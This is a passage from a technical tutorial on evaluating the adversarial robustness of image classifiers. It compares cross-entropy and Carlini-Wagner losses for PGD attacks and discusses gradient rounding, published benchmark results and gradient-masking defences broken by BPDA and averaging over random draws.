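as Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, do. Carlini and Wagner's objective compares the target with every other class instead of only the true one. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3, the target 4 and a third class 5. Then z_t − z_y is +1, and the image is misclassified, but as the third class. For measuring robust accuracy that is enough. An attacker who needs the network to answer t has to use the stricter comparison.

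### What kappa does

Carlini and Wagner's full objective has one more parameter, kappa:

f = max( largest z_i among the classes other than t − z_t, −kappa )

The optimiser minimises f, which stops falling once the target class's logit exceeds all others by at least kappa. Carlini and Wagner set kappa to 0 in their main experiments. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that f is then zero as soon as the attack succeeds, and after that the optimiser only reduces the distance from the original image. The resulting images lie close to the decision boundary. A higher kappa generally produces images further beyond the boundary, which the network misclassifies with more confidence. Carlini and Wagner proposed using these images to test whether adversarial examples transfer to another network.

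CW-PGD has no distance to reduce, so this reason for setting kappa to 0 disappears. The challenge code from Mądry's group uses 50. Its loss, which PGD maximises, is

loss = −relu(correct_logit − wrong_logit + 50)

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero and wrong_logit is the largest logit of any wrong class. The number added inside the brackets is kappa. Apart from a constant, this is the CW loss with a ceiling at kappa:

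| Lead of the true class | Loss, kappa = 0 | Gradient, kappa = 0 | Loss, kappa = 50 | Gradient, kappa = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | nonzero | −53 | nonzero |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | nonzero | −50.1 | nonzero |
| −0.5 (misclassified) | 0 | zero | −49.5 | nonzero |
| −60 (misclassified) | 0 | zero | 0 | zero |

With kappa = 0, the gradient is zero once a wrong class has the highest logit, and since the sign of zero is zero, the image stops changing. With kappa = 50, the image keeps changing until the wrong class leads by 50, which seldom happens on networks with small logits, so the setting has almost no effect as a limit there. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) examines two such networks, both defended and trained on CIFAR-10, in which the top logit leads the next by no more than 10.

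Kappa doesn't change robust accuracy if the program stores every success. While the image is correctly classified, the gradients are the same for kappa = 0 and a higher kappa, so both runs follow the same path to their first adversarial example. If the program returns only the last point, kappa = 0 is safer, because a run with a higher kappa keeps moving after its first success and can cross back over the decision boundary. A higher kappa is better when the attack should continue after its first success, as in adversarial training.

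### The two gradients

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the logits:

L = −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K) )

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to z_i gives exp(z_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_i. The derivative of L is therefore p_i for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the true class. Write grad z_i for the gradient of logit i with respect to the image. The chain rule then gives

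grad L = −(1 − p_y) · grad z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i · grad z_i

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so this factor can be taken out:

grad L = (1 − p_y) · ( sum over i ≠ y of q_i · grad z_i − grad z_y )

where q_i = p_i / (1 − p_y) is class i's share of the probability on the wrong classes. The CW loss involves only two logits. If r is the runner-up, meaning the wrong class with the largest logit, then below the kappa ceiling

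grad CW = grad z_r − grad z_y

Both gradients move the image away from the true class. The cross-entropy gradient also moves it towards a weighted average of all the wrong classes, while the CW gradient moves it towards only the highest-scoring wrong class.

With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the cross-entropy gradient is the CW gradient multiplied by the positive factor 1 − p_y. Taking the sign removes this factor, so the two attacks take identical steps in exact arithmetic. The losses also rank points identically, because the cross-entropy loss equals log(1 + exp(CW)), which increases with the CW loss. Auto-PGD would therefore shorten its steps at the same checkpoints with either loss. Any difference between the attacks must come from rounding, additional classes or the ceiling on the CW loss at kappa.

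### When the softmax rounds to 1

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Take two classes again and let D be the true class's lead, z_y − z_r. The softmax gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−D))

The next 32-bit floating-point number after 1 is 1 + 2^−23. When D exceeds 24 · log 2, or about 16.6, exp(−D) is less than half that gap, 2^−24, so 1 + exp(−D) rounds to exactly 1. The computed p_y is then 1, and the true class's coefficient, 1 − p_y, is exactly 0.

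The runner-up's coefficient lasts much longer, because a 32-bit number can be extremely small as long as nothing has to be added to it. At D = 87, exp(−D) reaches the smallest number that the format stores with full precision. Some hardware replaces anything smaller with zero, while other hardware keeps a cruder value until D is about 104. The cross-entropy gradient thus fails in stages:

| Lead of the true class | True-class term | Runner-up term | Sign step |
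|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17 | Present | Present | Correct, apart from small rounding errors |
| 17 to 87 | Zero | Tiny | Follows grad z_r alone |
| 87 to 104 | Zero | Tiny or zero, depending on the hardware | Follows grad z_r alone, or no step |
| Above 104 | Zero | Zero | No step |

Between 17 and 87, the attack still moves, but sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising a pixel increases the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's at a rate of 2. The attacker should lower that pixel, since 1 − 2 is negative. Without the true-class term, the gradient is a tiny positive number. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it raises the pixel by the full step, and a check for zero gradients would not catch the error.

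Defensive distillation pushed networks into this range, apparently by accident. The method divides the logits by a temperature T during training but not afterwards, so the network learns logits about T times larger. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute logits summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Attacks based on cross-entropy stalled because their gradients rounded to zero, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. They also found that dividing the logits by T before the softmax makes some older attacks work again, but not FGSM, and they could not explain why FGSM still failed.

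A demonstration in secml-torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* attacks a distilled MNIST network on three images, with epsilon = 0.3 and 200 steps of 0.005. PGD with the cross-entropy loss leaves accuracy at 100%. Using the difference between logits as the loss, with everything else unchanged, reduces accuracy to 0%. Three images are too few to estimate robust accuracy, but they are enough to show that the loss caused the cross-entropy attack to fail.

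In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein tested the same explanation by rescaling the logits while keeping the loss the same. They divided the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the network's predictions. They then ran 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images with epsilon = 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to make it far more effective.

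The result is unsurprising given the size of this network's logits. Yu and Xu plot its leads, which run into the thousands and beyond 10,000. Dividing a lead of 10,000 by 10 or 100 leaves 1,000 or 100, and at either size little or nothing of the gradient remains. Only dividing by 1,000 brings the lead down to 10, inside the safe range. Yu and Xu calculate that with 64-bit numbers the gradient vanishes at a lead of about 744, so switching to them would not have helped at leads this large.

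The CW loss contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not round to zero when the correct class's logit is far above the others. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 makes the gradient 1,000 times larger and does not change its signs. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) claims only that the CW loss reduces the scaling problem, and an extreme enough rescaling could still push the numbers out of range. Croce and Hein designed their difference-of-logits-ratio loss to be independent of scale.

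An attacker loses this protection by computing the difference from probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, use the name PGDCW, but their printed formula subtracts softmax outputs. With two classes, the gradient of p_r − p_y is

2 · p_y · (1 − p_y) · (grad z_r − grad z_y)

which vanishes as p_y approaches 1, just as it does for cross-entropy. This may only be a slip of notation, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get the rounding problem back.

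Logits of very large magnitude can also break CW code. The challenge code excludes the true class from the maximum by replacing its logit with −10,000. If every wrong logit were lower than that, the maximum would return this constant, and the largest wrong logit would not contribute to the gradient. Using minus infinity instead avoids the problem.

### Three classes and opposite steps

With more than two classes, the losses can disagree even in exact arithmetic. Take a single pixel and three classes, the first of them the true one, with probabilities

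p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)

Suppose that the three logits change at rates of 0, 1 and −3 as the pixel value rises. The cross-entropy gradient for this pixel is

−0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · (−3) = −0.1

and the CW gradient is

1 − 0 = +1

Cross-entropy PGD lowers the pixel, and CW-PGD raises it. The third class has half the runner-up's probability, but its logit is three times as sensitive to the pixel, so it reverses the sign of the weighted average.

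The direction of the cross-entropy step also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits squares the probabilities before normalisation, to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. The wrong classes' shares change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/5 and 1/5, so the gradient now has the same sign as 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 3 = +0.2. Cross-entropy PGD then raises the pixel too, although the network predicts the same classes as before.

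Scaling the logits up gives the runner-up a larger share of the gradient's weight on the wrong classes. In the limit, without rounding error, cross-entropy PGD takes the same steps as CW-PGD. Scaling the logits down makes the shares more equal, until the attack works towards all the wrong classes at once. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which calls CW-PGD "PGD-cw", prefers it because it concentrates on the two most likely classes "instead of penalizing all classes equally". That describes cross-entropy correctly only when the logits are nearly equal.

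These shares probably also explain a result that Yu and Xu attribute to rounding. They rescaled the logits at every step so that the top logit kept a fixed lead over the next, and found that cross-entropy PGD grew weaker as this lead shrank towards zero. Higher precision should have reduced any effect of rounding, but 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic all gave a similar pattern. The attack more likely weakened because nearly equal logits spread it over all the wrong classes.

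### When committing to the runner-up helps

Committing to one class helps when many unlikely classes together outweigh the runner-up. Replace the third class in the example with ten classes, each with a probability of 0.01 and a logit that changes at a rate of −3. The cross-entropy gradient is again

0.2 · 1 − 10 · 0.01 · 3 = −0.1

and the CW gradient is again +1. Suppose the logits are exactly linear in the pixel and, in arbitrary units, epsilon is 1.3. The runner-up overtakes the true class once the pixel has risen by log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25, so CW-PGD succeeds. Each of the ten small classes overtakes it only after the pixel has fallen by log(0.7/0.01)/3 = 1.42, so cross-entropy PGD, starting at the original image, reaches the edge of the box and fails.

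At that edge, the true class has a probability of 12% and each of the ten small classes about 9%. The cross-entropy there is 2.10, compared with 0.72 at the adversarial example on the other side. Cross-entropy PGD has found the highest loss in the box, so more steps or restarts would not improve on it. *Robust Federated Inference* reports that the CW loss gave stronger attacks in its experiments, as one would expect if cases like this are common.

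### When it traps the search

The original three-class example shows the opposite outcome if epsilon is 0.8. Reaching the runner-up class still requires raising the pixel by 1.25, which the box does not allow, but reaching the third class requires lowering it by only log(0.7/0.1)/3 = 0.65. Cross-entropy PGD lowers the pixel and succeeds, while CW-PGD raises it to the limit and stops with the true class still ahead by 0.45.

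Further steps don't help CW-PGD, because each step raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the third class's, so the runner-up stays the runner-up. A random start can help. If the pixel starts more than 0.17 below its original value, the third class has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, so CW-PGD lowers the pixel further and succeeds. A uniform random start lands in this range 39% of the time, so the probability that five independent runs all fail is about 8%. Random starts help less on real images, because random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out and often leave the order of the classes unchanged.

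Gao and colleagues also object that the maximum in the CW loss takes only one wrong class into account at each step, when another class might have led to a better adversarial example. They instead maximise z_t − z_y separately for each wrong class t and keep the best result, which raised the success rate by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had already described an untargeted attack as needing less computation than attacking every target in turn, but often being less accurate. In the three-class example, a run aimed at the third class succeeds from any starting point. Attacking every target takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, so with many classes an attacker has to select a few likely targets.

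## What the Carlini-Wagner objective changes in measured results

Either loss can beat the other on suitably chosen numbers, so only measurements on real networks can show how much the choice matters. In the first comparison, Mądry and colleagues ran both attacks on their PGD-trained networks, and the CW loss did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, with epsilon = 8, the network kept 46.8% accuracy under CW-PGD and 45.8% under CE-PGD, although the CW attack had 30 steps and the cross-entropy attack only 20. On MNIST, with epsilon = 0.3 and a single run of 40 steps for each attack, accuracy was 94.0% under CW-PGD and 93.2% under CE-PGD.

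On MNIST, the CW loss with kappa = 50 left 93.9% accuracy. The difference from 94.0% is ten of the 10,000 test images, and different random starts could easily produce it.

Kappa seems to matter more for transfer. When Mądry and colleagues built the adversarial images on an independently trained copy of the MNIST network, the target kept 97.0% accuracy under CW-PGD, 96.4% under CW-PGD with kappa = 50, and 96.0% under CE-PGD. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, where the target kept 78.7% accuracy under 30 steps of CW-PGD and 64.2% under only seven steps of CE-PGD. Even FGSM transferred better than CW-PGD, leaving accuracy at 67.0%. If kappa was 0 in the CIFAR-10 test, as the labels suggest, the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the copy, which may explain the poor transfer.

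### Changing only the loss

Results from two networks are not enough to judge a loss. Croce and Hein made the broadest like-for-like comparison in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attacking the same 43 networks with each loss. The table below gives their results for eight CIFAR-10 networks under plain PGD, with 100 iterations, five restarts and a step size of epsilon/4.

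The PGD-trained, feature-scattering and Atzmon networks appeared in the section on step sizes. TRADES, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the output probabilities change under attack. Carmon and colleagues and, separately, Alayrac and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training data. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy training loss and released one network with adversarial training and one without. Epsilon is 0.031 for the TRADES and Atzmon networks and 8/255 for the rest.

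| Network | CE-PGD | CW-PGD | CE minus CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.83% | 45.82% | −0.99 |
| TRADES | 55.24% | 54.06% | 1.18 |
| Carmon | 61.86% | 60.72% | 1.14 |
| Alayrac | 60.72% | 61.85% | −1.13 |
| Pang, with adversarial training | 56.04% | 44.41% | 11.63 |
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 55.30% | 11.49 |
| Atzmon | 78.94% | 40.28% | 38.66 |
| Pang, without adversarial training | 85.73% | 0.54% | 85.19 |

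On the first four networks, the two losses give results about one point apart, and each gives the stronger attack on two networks. These small gaps are not due to chance, since Croce and Hein ran seven versions of each attack, including APGD, and the same loss was stronger all seven times on each network. The one-point advantage of cross-entropy that Mądry and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 also reappeared almost exactly, but on their MNIST network the advantage shrank from 0.8 points to 0.08.

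The full set includes 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. CW-PGD gave the lower accuracy on 16 of them and CE-PGD on nine, though on one of the nine the difference was a single image. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the count. Accuracy under CE-PGD was never more than 1.13 points below accuracy under CW-PGD, but accuracy under CW-PGD was more than two points lower on seven networks, and the largest gap was 85 points. CW-PGD is therefore the better choice for an evaluator with time for only one of these attacks.

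### What explains the large gaps

Croce and Hein demonstrated a cause for only one network in the table, Atzmon's, where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Atzmon and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, close to the CW-PGD figure. Testing their network with ordinary CE-PGD would have given nearly twice that accuracy.

Rounding is also the most likely explanation for Pang's networks, but this is an inference. Training with a loss other than softmax cross-entropy does not necessarily keep the logits on a scale that suits the softmax. On the network without adversarial training, accuracy under CE-PGD stayed between 85.67% and 85.73% for all three step sizes, while accuracy under PGD with the CW loss was at most 1.88%. Croce and Hein did not test the explanation directly by rescaling this network's logits.

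The two Pang networks also show how badly a poor loss can mislead someone developing a defence. Adding adversarial training appears to reduce robust accuracy from 85.73% to 56.04% under CE-PGD, but raises it from 0.54% to 44.41% under CW-PGD. A developer who looked only at the cross-entropy results would have discarded adversarial training, the part of the defence that worked. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% without adversarial training and 55.0% with it, so they had the order right, but both figures were too high.

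On the feature-scattering network, the choice of loss explains only part of why PGD overestimates robust accuracy. Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss lowers the measured accuracy by 11 points, and a step size of 2 · epsilon lowers it by nearly seven more, to 48.59%, which is still well above AutoAttack's figure. Vanishing gradients alone would not make the CW result so sensitive to the step size. A rough loss surface could affect both attacks, but it is unclear why it would affect the CW attack less.

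Robust accuracies measured with the two losses can be close to each other and still both be far too high. One of two networks by Wang and Zhang kept 69.10% accuracy under CE-PGD and 65.86% under CW-PGD, but only 26.93% under AutoAttack. CE-PGD and CW-PGD use the same loop and depend on gradients of the same logits, so they can easily fail together.

### How the training loss affects the gap

Vanishing gradients cannot explain gaps of two to five points on networks where CE-PGD already works fairly well. Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence on these gaps. They trained the same architectures with four defences and attacked them with both losses, using epsilon = 8/255 and 20 steps of size epsilon/4.

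The first defence, which they call AT, is ordinary adversarial training on PGD examples with cross-entropy. The others add a penalty when the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image differ. TRADES compares the probabilities, and adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares the logits. MART also compares probabilities, and gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure of the true class. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

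| Training | CE-PGD | CW-PGD | CE minus CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 54.12% | 53.15% | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 55.23% | 52.67% | 2.56 |
| ALP | 56.11% | 53.26% | 2.85 |
| MART | 57.11% | 52.38% | 4.73 |

MART is the best of the four under cross-entropy and the worst under the CW loss, while AT moves from last place to second. MART's three-point lead over AT clearly disappears under the CW loss, but the new order is not very secure because the differences are at most 0.9 points. AT is last again under AutoAttack.

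Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network on CIFAR-10, both networks on CIFAR-100, and the ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In all five cases, AT had the smallest gap between the two attacks and MART the largest. On SVHN, the gap was 1.8 points for AT and 6.0 points for MART. The training loss therefore seems to affect how much CE-PGD overstates robustness.

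The reason is less certain. One possible explanation, which Xu and colleagues do not test, is that a network can keep a penalty on changing outputs low by keeping its probabilities fairly even on every image, which spreads the cross-entropy gradient over many wrong classes. If this were the full explanation, we would expect the gap to grow with the number of classes, but the evidence is mixed. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 for AT, TRADES and ALP, but slightly narrower for MART. On the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested, with 1,000 classes, CE-PGD was slightly stronger, at 31.4% against 31.6%.

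The training loss does not determine which attack is stronger either. Xu's AT networks and the network by Mądry and colleagues used the same kind of training, but CW-PGD was about one point stronger on Xu's networks and one point weaker on Mądry's. Gaps of this size probably depend on details such as the architecture and when training stopped. If Xu's code follows the printed formula, which uses probabilities in place of logits, the results are not strictly those of CW-PGD.

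### Defences that improve only the cross-entropy figure

A change in the scale of the logits can look like a gain in robustness. Hypersphere embedding, an addition to adversarial training, normalises both the features in the network's last hidden layer and the weights of its final layer. The logits then depend only on the angles between them. Xu and colleagues added it to TRADES and got these results with a ResNet-18:

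| Dataset | CE-PGD, TRADES | CE-PGD, with embedding | CW-PGD, TRADES | CW-PGD, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.23% | 61.45% | 52.67% | 52.08% |
| SVHN | 61.28% | 67.32% | 57.39% | 56.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.39% | 31.70% | 27.10% | 25.51% |

On every dataset, accuracy went up under CE-PGD and down under CW-PGD. The six-point gain under CE-PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would be large enough to publish. Xu and colleagues suspect that the embedding rescales the logits in a way that weakens cross-entropy attacks. That fits the results well, but they did not test it by undoing the scaling on these networks.

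Xu and colleagues' own defence is open to a milder form of the same objection. It keeps the ordinary logits and adds a training term based on the angles. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under CE-PGD by 1.5 to 3.9 points across the four kinds of training. Under CW-PGD, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.9. They argue that the defence does not obscure gradients, partly because stronger attacks such as CW-PGD succeed more often than weaker ones. That does not answer the objection. CW-PGD can be the stronger attack because the defence has made cross-entropy a worse guide, so the gain has to hold under CW-PGD as well.

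### Changing the loss compared with adding restarts

Switching PGD from the CE loss to the CW loss lowers measured accuracy more than adding restarts to CE-PGD does. Xu and colleagues also attacked seven networks from published defences, first with one run of CE-PGD and then with five random restarts. The extra runs lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Switching to the CW loss instead, still with one run, lowered it by 1.3 to 3.9 points and took a fifth of the computation of the five CE-PGD runs.

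Figures from different papers are a poor basis for comparing losses, even if the attacks sound alike. Three of those seven networks match networks in Croce and Hein's study in architecture and in clean accuracy to the second decimal, so they are almost certainly the same. Both groups used five restarts and steps of epsilon/4, but Croce and Hein ran 100 steps and Xu's group ran 20. On Carmon's network, Croce and Hein's CE-PGD reduced accuracy to 61.86%, and Xu's CW-PGD reduced it to 62.74%. Comparing these two figures would make cross-entropy look like the stronger loss, although CW was stronger in each paper's own comparison.

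### Averages that depend on three networks

Croce and Hein also report average robust accuracy over all 43 networks. For PGD with momentum and a step size of epsilon/4, it was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. The 4.42-point gap between these averages does not show that the CW loss usually lowers accuracy by more than four points.

The gap in accuracy between the two losses is usually much smaller than the 4.42-point average. Three networks account for about three quarters of the total difference: Pang's network without adversarial training (85 points), Atzmon's on CIFAR-10 (39 points), and an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, which kept 20.27% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the CW loss. Without those three, the average gap falls to 1.15 points. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the median gap under plain PGD is 0.71 points.

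For a typical adversarially trained network, the CW loss changes the measured result only slightly. The average over 43 networks depends mostly on how many broken defences Croce and Hein included. The reason to run the second attack is that an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a new defence is typical or one of the few extreme cases.

### PGD and CW columns in recent papers

Many recent defence papers report results under both PGD and CW, and often under AutoAttack as well. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports all three for small networks that learn from a larger robust one. Its method came first under every attack, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with both architectures tested, but its lead over the strongest rival under AutoAttack was only 0.44 to 0.72 points. Xu's four defences changed rank between attacks despite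 much larger gaps, so agreement across attacks is useful when the lead is this small.

Comparing the two attacks' results is a fair test of the losses only if the other settings match. *MemLoss* gives both attacks the same epsilon, step size and number of steps, but lists five restarts for cross-entropy PGD and mentions none for the CW version. If the CW attack had only one run, the comparison favours cross-entropy. That advantage may be small, judging by the effect of restarts on Xu's networks, but it is about as large as many of the gaps in Croce and Hein's study.

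*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports robust accuracy under PGD, "C&W" and AutoAttack, all within the L-infinity ball. It also measures robust overfitting as robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, using ten-step PGD unless it states otherwise. A defence that makes cross-entropy a poor guide for the attack could distort both accuracies, so repeating the measurement with the CW loss would be useful.

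A column headed "C&W" may report the original C&W attack instead of CW-PGD. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses FGSM and PGD as L-infinity attacks, but its C&W attack is the original one, which puts no limit on the perturbation. The paper correctly reports that attack's result as an average Euclidean distance instead of an accuracy. This distance can't be compared directly with a PGD accuracy, so it doesn't show which loss works better inside the ball.

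### Combining the two attacks image by image

An evaluation that runs both attacks should count an image as robust only if neither attack fools the network on it, instead of reporting the lower of the two accuracies. The same rule already applies to restarts of a single attack. Croce and Hein point out that attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, in which case the combined accuracy is lower than the accuracy under either attack alone.

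Here is an invented example with ten images, all of which the network classifies correctly before the attack:

| Attack | Images it fools the network on | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CE-PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| CW-PGD | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Either attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |

CW-PGD is the weaker attack here, but it succeeds on image 6, which CE-PGD misses. At least one of the attacks succeeds on six of the ten images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 40%. Reporting the lower column would give 50%, and averaging the columns would give 55%, both of which are too high.

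Readers of a published table usually cannot do this calculation, because two percentages do not show how far the successes overlap. If a and b are the two robust accuracies and c is the clean accuracy, the combined figure can lie anywhere from

a + b − c (or zero, if that is negative)

up to the smaller of a and b. The lower limit applies when every image that the network classifies correctly at first survives at least one of the attacks. For the PGD-trained network in Croce and Hein's study, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%, the range is from 3.5% to 44.83%. The true figure is surely close to the top, because both attacks tend to succeed on images that were near a decision boundary to begin with, but only someone with the per-image results can say how close.

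Storing those results takes one bit per image for each attack. As with restarts, the second attack needs to run only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the first. On this network, running CE-PGD first would leave 4,483 of the 10,000 test images for CW-PGD, and running CW-PGD first would leave 4,582 for CE-PGD, so the order hardly affects the amount of computation. The order matters much more on Pang's network without adversarial training, where running CW-PGD first would leave 54 images for the second attack and running CE-PGD first would leave 8,573.

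## When the attack fails although adversarial examples exist

CE-PGD and CW-PGD both get their step directions by backpropagating through the same network. If those directions are useless, both attacks tend to fail on the same images, so combining their results hardly helps. This is called gradient masking, where the ball contains adversarial examples but the gradients don't lead to them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, one of them the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and their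 claims held up.

### Layers without a useful gradient

Changing the objective often cannot help. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss with respect to the pixels is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. Switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss changes only the first factor. If a layer rounds its input to a few levels, the second factor is zero almost everywhere, and neither attack moves from its starting point.

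The standard remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real layer in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a similar, smooth function in the backward pass. If a preprocessing step's output is close to its input, that function can be the identity, whose derivative is 1.

Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1, so 0.52 becomes 0.5, and the CW loss rises by 3 per unit increase in the rounded value. The true derivative of the loss with respect to the original pixel value is zero, but BPDA gives 3, so the attack keeps raising the pixel. The loss stays the same until the pixel passes 0.55, when the rounded value jumps to 0.6 and the loss rises by 0.3.

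The smooth function should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse, probably because the network had trained against an attack too weak to teach it much. (The paper's formula recovers the encoding from the smooth version by rounding down, which gives zeros almost everywhere.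 It should round up.)

### The k-winners-take-all defence

Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but Xiao and colleagues did it deliberately in 2020 with an activation function called k-winners-take-all. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has three units and keeps only the k = 2 largest outputs, setting the other to zero. Outputs of (5, 2.01, 2) become (5, 2.01, 0). If a tiny change to the image makes them (5, 2, 2.01), the layer passes on (5, 0, 2.01), so a shift of 0.01 changes two values by about 2. Backpropagation treats the zeroed unit as a constant, so the gradient doesn't show that a swap is near.

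Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network with 79.28% clean accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that APGD with cross-entropy lowered the robust accuracy to 39.99%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels and uses only the network's outputs. An attacker who also has the weights should do at least as well, so a gradient attack that leaves nearly twice the accuracy is a clear sign of gradient masking.

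Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, analysed the defence further, using two ResNet-18 networks at epsilon = 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved the image in a random direction and plotted the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. This difference stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again within a change of 0.1% of the input. It is the CW loss with its sign reversed, so the plateaus affect CW-PGD as well as CE-PGD.

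They estimated the slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of epsilon at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. PGD training alone gives far higher accuracy under attack than 0.16%, so the defence had also undermined the adversarial training.

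The attack takes about two million network evaluations per image. The earlier example needed that many gradient calculations for 10,000 images, with ten restarts of 20 steps per image.

The printed formula could mislead anyone repeating this work, because it averages backpropagated gradients, which are all zero on a staircase. A sound estimate compares the loss at pairs of points, x + d and x − d, and so picks up the jumps. Tramèr and colleagues had planned to use differences of this kind, and their code may well do so.

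### Networks that answer at random

Some defences switch off random units, or resize the image at random, each time the network runs. A single backward pass then gives the gradient for one random draw, which the network may never repeat, so the gradients of both losses are noisy.

The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws before taking its sign. This method, Expectation over Transformation, also produces adversarial examples that can remain adversarial after rotation and zoom. Suppose a pixel's average derivative is 0.1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, and an average of 100 draws gives it 84% of the time.

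Far fewer draws are often enough. Stochastic activation pruning, another of the nine ICLR defences, switches off random units in every layer. Its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at epsilon = 0.031.

A defence by Xie and colleagues enlarges an ImageNet picture to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger frame. An attacker only has to sample some of the 12,528 combinations of size and position at each step. Averaging over these samples lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although Xie and colleagues had called an attack over many combinations "computationally impossible".

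Randomness can also make an attack record false successes. The procedure described earlier stores any point that the network gets wrong, which is valid if the network always gives the same answer for the same input. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 5%, an attack with 100 steps would record at least one "success" on 99.4% of the images without changing a pixel. The attacker should therefore test each final image again with fresh draws of the defence's randomness. Athalye and colleagues applied a strict version of this test to the resizing defence, counting a success only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to 0%.

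Gradient-free attacks are a poor substitute for gradient-based ones on randomised models, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* names as the most common kind of model on which they fail. The paper recommends first fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is the cause.

### Many repeated stages of computation

PixelDefend, also from ICLR 2018, uses a generative model to clean up the image pixel by pixel before classifying it. Backpropagation through such a process multiplies one factor per stage. After 100 stages, the product is about 2 · 10^−10 if every factor is 0.8 and about 80 million if every factor is 1.2.

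Taking the sign of the gradient cancels shrinkage common to all pixels, but it can't restore entries that have already rounded to zero or directions lost to rounding errors. The CW loss doesn't avoid the problem either, because the long product of derivatives comes from the cleaning process.

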